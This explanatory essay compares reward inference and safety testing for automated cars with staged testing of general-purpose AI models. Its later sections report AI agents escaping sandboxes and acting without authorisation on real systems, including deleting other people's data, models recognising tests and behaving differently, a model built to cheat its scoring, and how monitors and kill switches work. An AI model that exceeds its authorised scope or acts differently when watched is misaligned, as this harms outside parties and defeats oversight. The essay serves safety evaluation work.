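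Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that look for levels where the policy has high regret and repeat them more often. In the corner maze, all of these methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, given the exact best score for each level, worked in all three of their games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But the same method did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated game with keys and chests when the best score was estimated from the policy's own attempts.

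This is a promising way to find the 35-metres-per-second case without anyone having to think of it. But the method assumes the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, as the researchers acknowledge. It can correct a policy that learned the wrong goal from the right reward, but it can't correct the reward itself. If the car maker supplied "keep 50 metres" as the reward, the search would find no regret at 35 metres per second for a car that kept 50 metres.

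### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Writing the reward by hand avoids the ambiguity of inference, but the reward can still be wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely. For nine of these, they could calculate how the hand-written reward scored a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher score.

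They then calculated the crash rate at which each reward function would score driving the same as staying parked. In an invented example, a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway loses 900. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when nine trips in ten succeed, because nine successes earn 900 points and one crash loses them. At that rate, the car would crash about once every 95 kilometres.

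By this measure, even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The rewards came from research projects, one of them a racing game, so the figures do not describe cars on sale. A low crash penalty can help a program learn, because one that starts with a very high penalty may never move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

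All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions in which the team watched the car. The engineers who tuned an exhaust controller found this problem when they moved it to a rig. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that reward design for driving still receives too little attention, and that the right balance of goals depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

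Engineers can apply the same checks to an inferred reward, even if it is an unreadable neural network, because the checks use only its scores. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate such a reward fully without already knowing the right one, and suggest their checks as a partial test. The checks work where everyone agrees on the answer. For example, both gap rules would correctly score a 50-metre gap above a 5-metre gap at 35 metres per second. The checks would therefore catch a reward that encourages tailgating, but they would not show whether a 50-metre gap is better than a 70-metre one.

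### Recorded drivers who never crashed, and a model that did

An inferred reward can also fail in the situations it was inferred from. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tests a model that some experimental controllers use to predict what nearby drivers will do. The model assumes that a driver balances four features: keeping a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. IRL estimates how much weight the driver gives to each.

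The researchers took 5,581 lane changes from drone recordings of German motorways and fitted the weights separately to each one. The fitting failed for 2,302 and produced a simulated driver for each of the other 3,279. The researchers then put each simulated driver back into the situation it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of how the other cars would move.

| Behaviour | Recorded drivers | Simulated drivers |
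|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 100% | 40.2% |
| Collided | 0% | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 0% | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 0% | 15.0% |

The researchers traced many of the collisions to the model's collision feature, which measures danger by the distance between cars and not by how fast they are approaching each other. When a real driver moved into a lane close to another car travelling at a similar speed, the feature gave a high danger value. The inference method could explain the driver's choice only by giving collisions a low weight. The simulated driver then had little reason to avoid a collision, so it stayed in its lane and hit the slower car ahead.

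This is a warning about IRL with badly chosen features, but it doesn't show how often IRL fails in general. Each simulated driver learned from a single lane change and planned only a fifth of a second ahead, about 6 metres at motorway speed. Siebinga and colleagues doubt that more data would solve the problem, and recommend features based on the time left before a collision. The DriveIRL results support this advice, since the planner collided far more often without such a feature.

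The experiment also shows why comparing a learned driver with people takes more than one measure. The average distance between the simulated and recorded paths, for example, could have missed many of the collisions, because a car that hits its neighbour may be less than a metre from the recorded path. The researchers first checked whether each simulated driver made the same manoeuvre as the person, and then compared how the two carried it out. Even the simulated drivers that did change lanes were typically about 2 seconds from hitting the car ahead, compared with about 5 seconds for the recorded drivers.

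### Whether SOTIF covers a wrong objective

Under the SOTIF standard, a wrongly inferred objective could count as a gap in the specification or a limit of performance, depending on what the developer treats as the specification.

If the estimated reward is the specification, "keep 50 metres" is an insufficiency of specification, and driving at 35 metres per second is the triggering condition. The controller meets the specification, so verification reveals no fault. If the specification is instead a statement in words, such as "leave the gap that careful drivers would choose", the estimated reward is part of the implementation. The mistake is then a limit of performance, and engineers can look for it during verification.

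The written statement is the better choice for a developer, even though it is vaguer. It leaves the inferred reward open to challenge, and engineers have to explain what evidence connects that reward to the intention. If the reward were the specification, a policy that matched it perfectly could look like proof of safety.

Either way, the standard applies only if the wrong gap can lead to harm, and not if it merely makes passengers nervous.

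### What collisions and traffic law can settle

Developers can reply that the missing oracle matters less than it seems, because a collision is bad whatever the reward. Suppose the car ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², and the following car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay. To avoid a collision, the following car needs a gap of at least its own stopping distance, including the distance it travels during the delay, minus the stopping distance of the car ahead.

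| Speed | "Keep 50 metres" | "Keep 2 seconds" | Gap needed, half-second delay | Gap needed, one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 50 m | 30 m | 11 m | 19 m |
| 25 m/s | 50 m | 50 m | 23 m | 35 m |
| 35 m/s | 50 m | 70 m | 38 m | 55 m |

If the car takes one second to respond, a braking test at 35 metres per second rejects the rule "keep 50 metres" and passes "keep 2 seconds", and testers don't need to know what the drivers wanted. If the car takes half a second, both rules pass, so the test can't distinguish between them. A shorter delay therefore makes a collision test less informative about the objective, although it also makes inferring the wrong rule less dangerous.

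Traffic rules can narrow the choice further. The British Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 70 metres at 35 metres per second, so it would count against a gap of 50 metres. It sets only a minimum, so a car that always left five seconds would comply even if other drivers kept cutting in front of it.

Knox and colleagues point out that the law is hard to turn into a reward, since fines, court time and prison have no common unit and the rules vary by region. A test oracle avoids part of this difficulty because it can check each rule without weighing it against the others. But it cannot check preferences that no rule covers. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes safely but late, so passengers briefly wonder whether the driver has seen the danger.

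### Planning for several possible rewards

Bayesian IRL keeps many candidate rewards and gives each a probability. Engineers can then calculate how much a policy would lose under each candidate, and choose a policy that does acceptably under nearly all of them.

Suppose the engineers consider the two gap rules equally likely before they see any data. No number of recordings at 25 metres per second can change this, because both rules call for a 50-metre gap at that speed. At 35 metres per second, a car that keeps 50 metres loses nothing if "keep 50 metres" is right and 400 points if "keep 2 seconds" is right. Keeping 60 metres limits the loss to 100 points in either case. Because the rules still disagree at 35 metres per second, the engineers know they need evidence from speeds above 25.

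This is clearly better than a single estimate that hides the uncertainty, but the limit holds only if the right reward is among the candidates. Drivers might want a gap that grows with the square of speed, as braking distance does. That rule also gives 50 metres at 25 metres per second, but 98 metres at 35. The car that keeps 60 metres would then lose 1,444 points, far more than the limit of 100.

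### Choosing the most telling questions

People can serve as the oracle, but reviewing randomly chosen drives takes an enormous amount of time. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest test that can tell whether a robot's objective matches a person's, and compared such a test to a driving test. A robot passes if its policy earns nearly as much under the person's reward function as the best possible policy would, starting from any situation.

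The method works best when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the cruise control's reward subtracts w₁ points for every metre away from a 50-metre gap and w₂ for every metre away from a two-second gap. However many drives are made at 25 metres per second, they can't show which weight is larger, because a two-second gap at that speed is 50 metres. At 35 metres per second, a two-second gap is 70 metres, so a 70-metre gap loses 20w₁ points and a 50-metre gap loses 20w₂. If the controller prefers 70 metres in this single comparison, w₂ must be greater than w₁.

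Brown and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulation. A simulated person with a known reward compared pairs of drives, and a program turned the answers into a test. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. A pilot study that used comparisons by real people achieved 72 per cent accuracy. That is far too low to approve a car, but such a test could help engineers decide which drives to examine more closely.

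The questions are reliable only if the controller acts on the preferences it reports. The CoinRun player did not. It ran past the point that its own estimates rated highest. Engineers can instead put the controller in selected situations and watch what it does, but Brown and colleagues show that this cannot prove an exact match. The test also depends on the reward people wrote, so if they never considered wet roads, the questions may omit wet roads too.

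Comparisons can also improve the estimate. A common model assumes that people make more mistakes when two drives are nearly equally good. If 73 per cent of people prefer the 70-metre gap, its score is about one point higher than the alternative's on the model's scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between all possible stretches of driving, determine the reward for every step that can occur. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal less, because they give only the order, not the size of the differences. But the proof requires people to make mistakes exactly as the model assumes, which is unlikely.

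### Setting limits outside the inferred reward

Engineers can also write the most important requirements themselves and infer the rest. For example, a separate program could prevent the gap from falling below 1.8 seconds, which is 45 metres at 25 metres per second and 63 metres at 35. Engineers can test this limit at every stage in the usual way, since they know exactly what the program should do.

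The limit can also expose a mistaken objective. At 25 metres per second, it would override neither controller. At 35, it would constantly override the one that tries to keep a 50-metre gap, but never the one that keeps 70 metres. A log of overrides would therefore show that the inferred objective conflicts with the written limit, even if the car never came close to a collision. The engineers would still have to decide which of the two was wrong.

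Of the four replies, this one offers the most protection for the least effort, but it works only for requirements that engineers can state. They can add an upper limit of 2.2 seconds to stop the car from leaving too much room, and further limits on braking and acceleration. They rely less on the inferred reward with each limit they add, and if they can specify everything that matters, they have little reason to infer an objective.

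## Staged testing of general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can write software and answer medical questions, and nobody can write down everything that good behaviour requires across such varied tasks. Developers therefore infer part of the objective. They first train the model to predict text, then adjust it in a phase called post-training. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a description of the company's safety practices, says that it aligns its models to human preferences during this phase. Developers also use tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of checks.

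### From question sets to general release

Developers usually begin testing by sending the model fixed sets of requests, and people or programs grade the answers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on difficult requests from real users and from red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. Most such tests are open-loop, like replaying a recorded drive, because the next request does not depend on the model's last answer.

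Many models now work as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. Testing an agent requires a closed loop. In a test with simulated tools, another program, often a second language model, generates the result of each action. This resembles software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, since a real model runs in simulated surroundings. Developers also use sandboxes, which are isolated live environments with real computers and software. A sandbox is supposed to prevent the agent from reaching anything outside it.

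After that, people start using the model for real work, beginning with the developer's staff. The limited release to outsiders that follows can be brief. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on launch day, and ChatGPT's paying subscribers were to follow within days. By comparison, Waymo took about three years to extend its public driverless service from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

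| Stage | What the model works with | Nearest car test | Who could suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | Prepared requests | Replay of a recorded drive | Hardly anyone |
| Simulated tools | Invented results | SIL | Hardly anyone |
| Isolated live environment | Real computers and software | HIL or a proving ground | Outsiders, if the isolation fails |
| Staff use | The developer's own systems, the internet | Public road with a safety driver | The developer and outsiders |
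| Limited release | Selected customers' tasks | Driverless service in one city | Customers and outsiders |
| General release | Anyone's tasks | Driverless service in many cities | The public |

The comparison with cars is weakest in the last column. A simulated car cannot leave the computer, however badly the controller drives it. An AI model acts through software, so connecting a test computer to the wrong network can be enough to let it do real damage. Training carries the same risk, because the model takes many actions that no person watches individually.

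### Reviews between the stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by the Japanese news account 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

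The safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm by itself. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and then depends more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. Car makers face a similar change in safeguards when a car leaves the proving ground and a fence no longer protects the public.

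Problems found at one stage can lead to better tests at the next. OpenAI describes a model that kept trying to get round the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and reported back. The company uses such observations to strengthen its tests and safeguards before it gives more people access.

Testing safeguards separately can reveal a weakness that other safeguards mask. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of harmful requests. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with all safeguards on had refused the requests throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed the problem.

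The rules for passing a review are less precise than the stages. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds capability thresholds in twelve developers' policies.

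A capability threshold determines when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. The emergency-braking example in the SOTIF standard derives that limit from accident statistics. The word "sufficiently" leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the advice of its own safety group, although a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began hosting assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in November 2026. Outside assessors can check the evidence, but they also need an agreed limit on the remaining risk to judge it against.

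### When a model recognises the test

Like Volkswagen's emissions software, a language model can recognise a test from clues such as an implausible date or messages from a supposed colleague that read as if another model wrote them. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

Researchers can measure how well models distinguish tests from real use by asking them to sort records of both. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this with 1,000 records from 61 datasets in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent.

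A model that can sort records on request may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so developers also look for remarks about being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that this model's successor showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

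These measurements come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. Counting remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that it has. The consequences depend on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41.1 per cent of the tests, it will misbehave in 5.9 per cent of them, which understates the true rate but is still a useful warning. If it recognises 95 per cent, it will misbehave in 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate.

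OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

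Evaluation awareness at the rate Apollo measured would not explain the whole improvement. If Astra had behaved like its predecessor in the 59 per cent of cases where it did not recognise a test, it would still have gone too far in about 28 per cent of cases overall. Better training probably accounts for much of the difference, unless Astra recognised this test far more often than the other tests or recognised it without saying so. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

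Building tests from real work can make them more realistic. OpenAI replays records of its staff's sessions with Codex, its coding assistant, to forecast how a new model will misbehave. Real requests contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. But once the new model chooses a different action from the one on record, the response to that action has to be simulated, so the test is again partly artificial. The forecasts are still valuable because OpenAI can compare the predicted rates with those it observes when it later monitors staff use of the model, much as researchers on driving simulators want to pair simulated and real results.

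Developers can also check whether a test is able to expose a bad model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 tasks whose scoring it could cheat. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a model trained this way attacked the simulated platform in 38 per cent of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This comparison makes the ordinary models' results more informative than they would be alone. They would be more informative still if the deliberately spoiled model had also learned to behave well whenever it recognised a test, since that is the behaviour developers most need to detect.

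### Realism and isolation

A sandbox without internet access is safe but unrealistic, since most agents in ordinary use are online. Telling a model that it is offline does not provide the same safety. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret from a practice target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, the models acted without authorisation on real outside systems, and in some cases they read or deleted other people's data.

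Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. The instructions did not state which systems were within bounds. In one exercise, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In another, the model accidentally made its target unreachable. This made the task impossible, and the model tried to abort, but a second configuration error stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the runs had ended, and discovered this January incident in August.

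Engineers who run engine test benches would recognize these mistakes. A bench normally has an emergency stop that works independently of the controller under test, and staff check it before they start. They don't rely for safety on telling the controller that the engine is disconnected. Anthropic's new practices are closer to this. Evaluators must verify the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the task has a permitted solution. They must word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model exceeds these limits.

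OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and has its strongest models test the barriers. A central switch stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the switch fails. One of the Claude runs in these incidents contained about 2,000 actions. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so that model acted roughly once every 17 to 59 seconds. At that pace, a single agent could take at most about two more actions before the switch took effect. A team of 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI once used on a mathematics problem, could take between 6,000 and 20,000.

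People can take much longer to decide to stop a system than the switch takes to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Reviewers of an AI agent first have to work out whether its actions were part of the task, whereas a person on a test track who sees a car heading for the fence can immediately recognize a failure.

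A physical rig is also easier to seal than an AI test environment, and better procedures cannot remove that difference. A brake controller on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench sends a few known signals down known wires, and none of them can reach another building. An AI agent needs a general-purpose computer to show what it can do, and the same tools would help it act outside the test environment. Some tests also need internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions against real people's systems. Sealing the environment would have prevented this but also changed the test.

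Safer tests can be less informative in another way. The Claude models misbehaved in ambiguous situations, and clear limits and solvable tasks remove that ambiguity. A model could therefore pass every test under the new rules and still behave badly when a customer's instructions are vague. Anthropic admits that its earlier tests never combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It now tests that combination before release, but with a simulated internet.

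### Changing what the model thinks is real

After the incidents, Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the records and edited the evidence the models saw, so that researchers could change one clue at a time, as in the ablation on the small robot car. For Claude Opus 4.7, they recorded how often the model went on to access or try to change the real company's system.

| Edit to the record | Model acted on the real system |
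|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct instruction not to access the system | 0% |

Adding realism to the test made almost no difference here, because this model had already described the company as real in its reasoning. But it had still treated the company as part of the exercise, and it changed its behavior when told that it had no permission.

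Mythos 5, by contrast, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but edits that made it more obvious they were real mostly did not stop it. The model mentioned possible harm more often after these edits, but still continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had explained the incidents by pointing to what the models wrote about simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whichever way allowed them to continue. A model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of whether it would act differently in the real world, just as the CoinRun network's estimates of reward were a poor guide to where it would run.

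The researchers also recreated the situation from the start, with a simulated internet and an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Because the situation was fake, this experiment can't show how the models would act if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

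Recognising a simulation seems to have made the models behave worse, whereas Volkswagen's cars performed better when they detected a test. A model may behave well if it expects to be graded on its conduct, but badly if it treats its surroundings as a game in which nobody can be harmed. Evaluators can't correct for both effects with one adjustment, because they would have to know which is stronger in each test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

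Results also varied sharply between situations. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time Anthropic placed it at the decisive moment in the Mythos 5 record, but it almost never declined at the decisive moment in another record. Each test covered a single step that followed another model's actions, so the results don't predict what Opus 5 would do if it had handled the task from the start. But they show that an average over test situations means little unless the mix of situations resembles real use.

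### Rates without a denominator

Engineers can measure car crashes per kilometre, a unit everyone agrees on even where companies withhold their mileage. Tasks are a less uniform unit for AI models, because one task may be a one-line question and another may be 34 hours of work with access to a company's computers.

The incident rate depends heavily on which records are counted, as two searches by Anthropic show. In July 2026, Anthropic reported six runs with incidents among 141,006 cybersecurity runs, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered about 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added records came from situations where this failure was much less likely. Neither rate applies to ordinary customer use. The seven runs were also not independent, since all took place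 in exercises from one supplier and four involved the same real company.

The overall rate of a known failure is

rate = P(conditions arise) × P(harm, given the conditions).

Tests can estimate how likely a model is to cause severe harm when given an ambiguous and impossible task. In the recreated exercise, the figure for Mythos 5.1 was 33 per cent. At that rate, if such tasks make up one in 1,000 of all tasks, the model causes severe harm in about one task in 3,000. If they make up one in a million, it does so in about one in three million. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use, and notes that the auditor's provocation probably made the 33 per cent too high. Without the real frequencies, importance sampling cannot turn the test results into a rate of harm in real use.

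Developers could estimate those frequencies for a particular product. For example, they could take a random sample of a coding assistant's sessions and count how many contain an impossible task or unclear permissions. This would show how common a known hazard is in that product, but developers still couldn't estimate how often unknown hazards occur for the model as a whole, because customers keep finding new uses for it.

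### Operational design domains and SOTIF for AI models

An operational design domain (ODD) would make the counting easier by fixing the conditions of use. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the idea for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), arguing that assessors cannot judge a system's hazards without a defined context. For a coding assistant, the ODD might be editing one project's files, with no network access and no customer data.

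A developer can define an ODD for each product and leave the model itself general, which is what makes it useful, just as car makers use the same camera in several systems. Keeping the model within the ODD is harder. A car can compare its speed with a limit, but a conversation can drift from programming to medicine without crossing any measurable line. Limits on files, networks and accounts are easier to enforce than limits on subject matter. The experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that telling the model about a limit helps, and the Hugging Face incident shows why software outside the model should enforce it too.

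The vocabulary of SOTIF also fits the Claude incidents fairly well. No component of the model was broken. The functional insufficiency was its readiness to interpret evidence in favour of continuing, and the triggering condition was an impossible task with contradictory signs about whether the situation was real. The scenario was unknown and hazardous until July 2026. It became known once Anthropic could recreate it, and retraining has made the newer models less dangerous in it, but it is still hazardous, with severe harm in about a third of the recreated runs.

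The comparison fails when engineers have to decide what counts as one scenario. A car that copes with another vehicle cutting in at 80 km/h will usually cope at 81. With Opus 4.7, however, one added instruction reduced the rate of action from 69 per cent to zero, while a different addition left it nearly unchanged. Engineers who fix a problem in one version of a scenario therefore have less reason to assume that they have fixed it in similar versions. SOTIF helps AI developers look for causes and record what they find, but its measures of progress work poorly for AI models.

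### Safety cases for AI models

If no single rate can justify a release, developers have to combine different kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates for doing this. The templates build on earlier ones for autonomous systems and use the same basic structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack, offer testers' failed attempts as evidence, and argue that the testers tried hard enough for these failures to be convincing.

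Traditional safety cases assume that engineers built the system to a specification and can analyse how it might fail. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training, and that changing its instructions or connecting new tools can produce new behaviour. Their templates therefore make each discovery a reason to revise the case. For tasks with no agreed right answer, the templates include a pattern in which the developer argues that the AI adds no risk compared with existing practice.

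The GAMAB principle in the SOTIF standard rests on the same idea. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police and insurers record human crashes. In the paper's case study, a government uses AI to help evaluate tenders, and existing practice is a much less certain benchmark. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may ever have certified the people or programs that the AI is compared with.

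A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, but that argument fails once the model gains the skill. OpenAI could no longer make it for cybersecurity after placing Astra at the Critical level in that area. The safety case then had to rest on safeguards and on the model's behaviour, and behavioural test results are harder to interpret if the model can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Even an argument from inability assumes that the model did its best in the test.

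OpenAI wants to apply safety cases earlier than car makers usually do. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. The earlier timing makes sense when a model can cause harm during training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

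Safety cases that looked rigorous have failed even for well-understood machines. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's recently completed safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. An AI developer that wants to release a model on schedule has a similar reason to look for reassuring evidence.

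The best available response is to give outside reviewers wide access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, examine records from outside the period in question and speak to employees about confidential matters. SecureBio's test shows that outside testing can also lead to changes in a model before release, although SecureBio had only about three weeks between first access and launch. Reviewers will often need longer to find unexpected behaviour in a system with no fixed list of uses.

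The safety case also has to stay current as the model changes. Lee and colleagues note that many organisations build on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A government department that has argued carefully for the safety of its tender-evaluation system could be relying on evidence about a model it no longer uses. The department can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, or attach a test to each claim and rerun the tests after every update.
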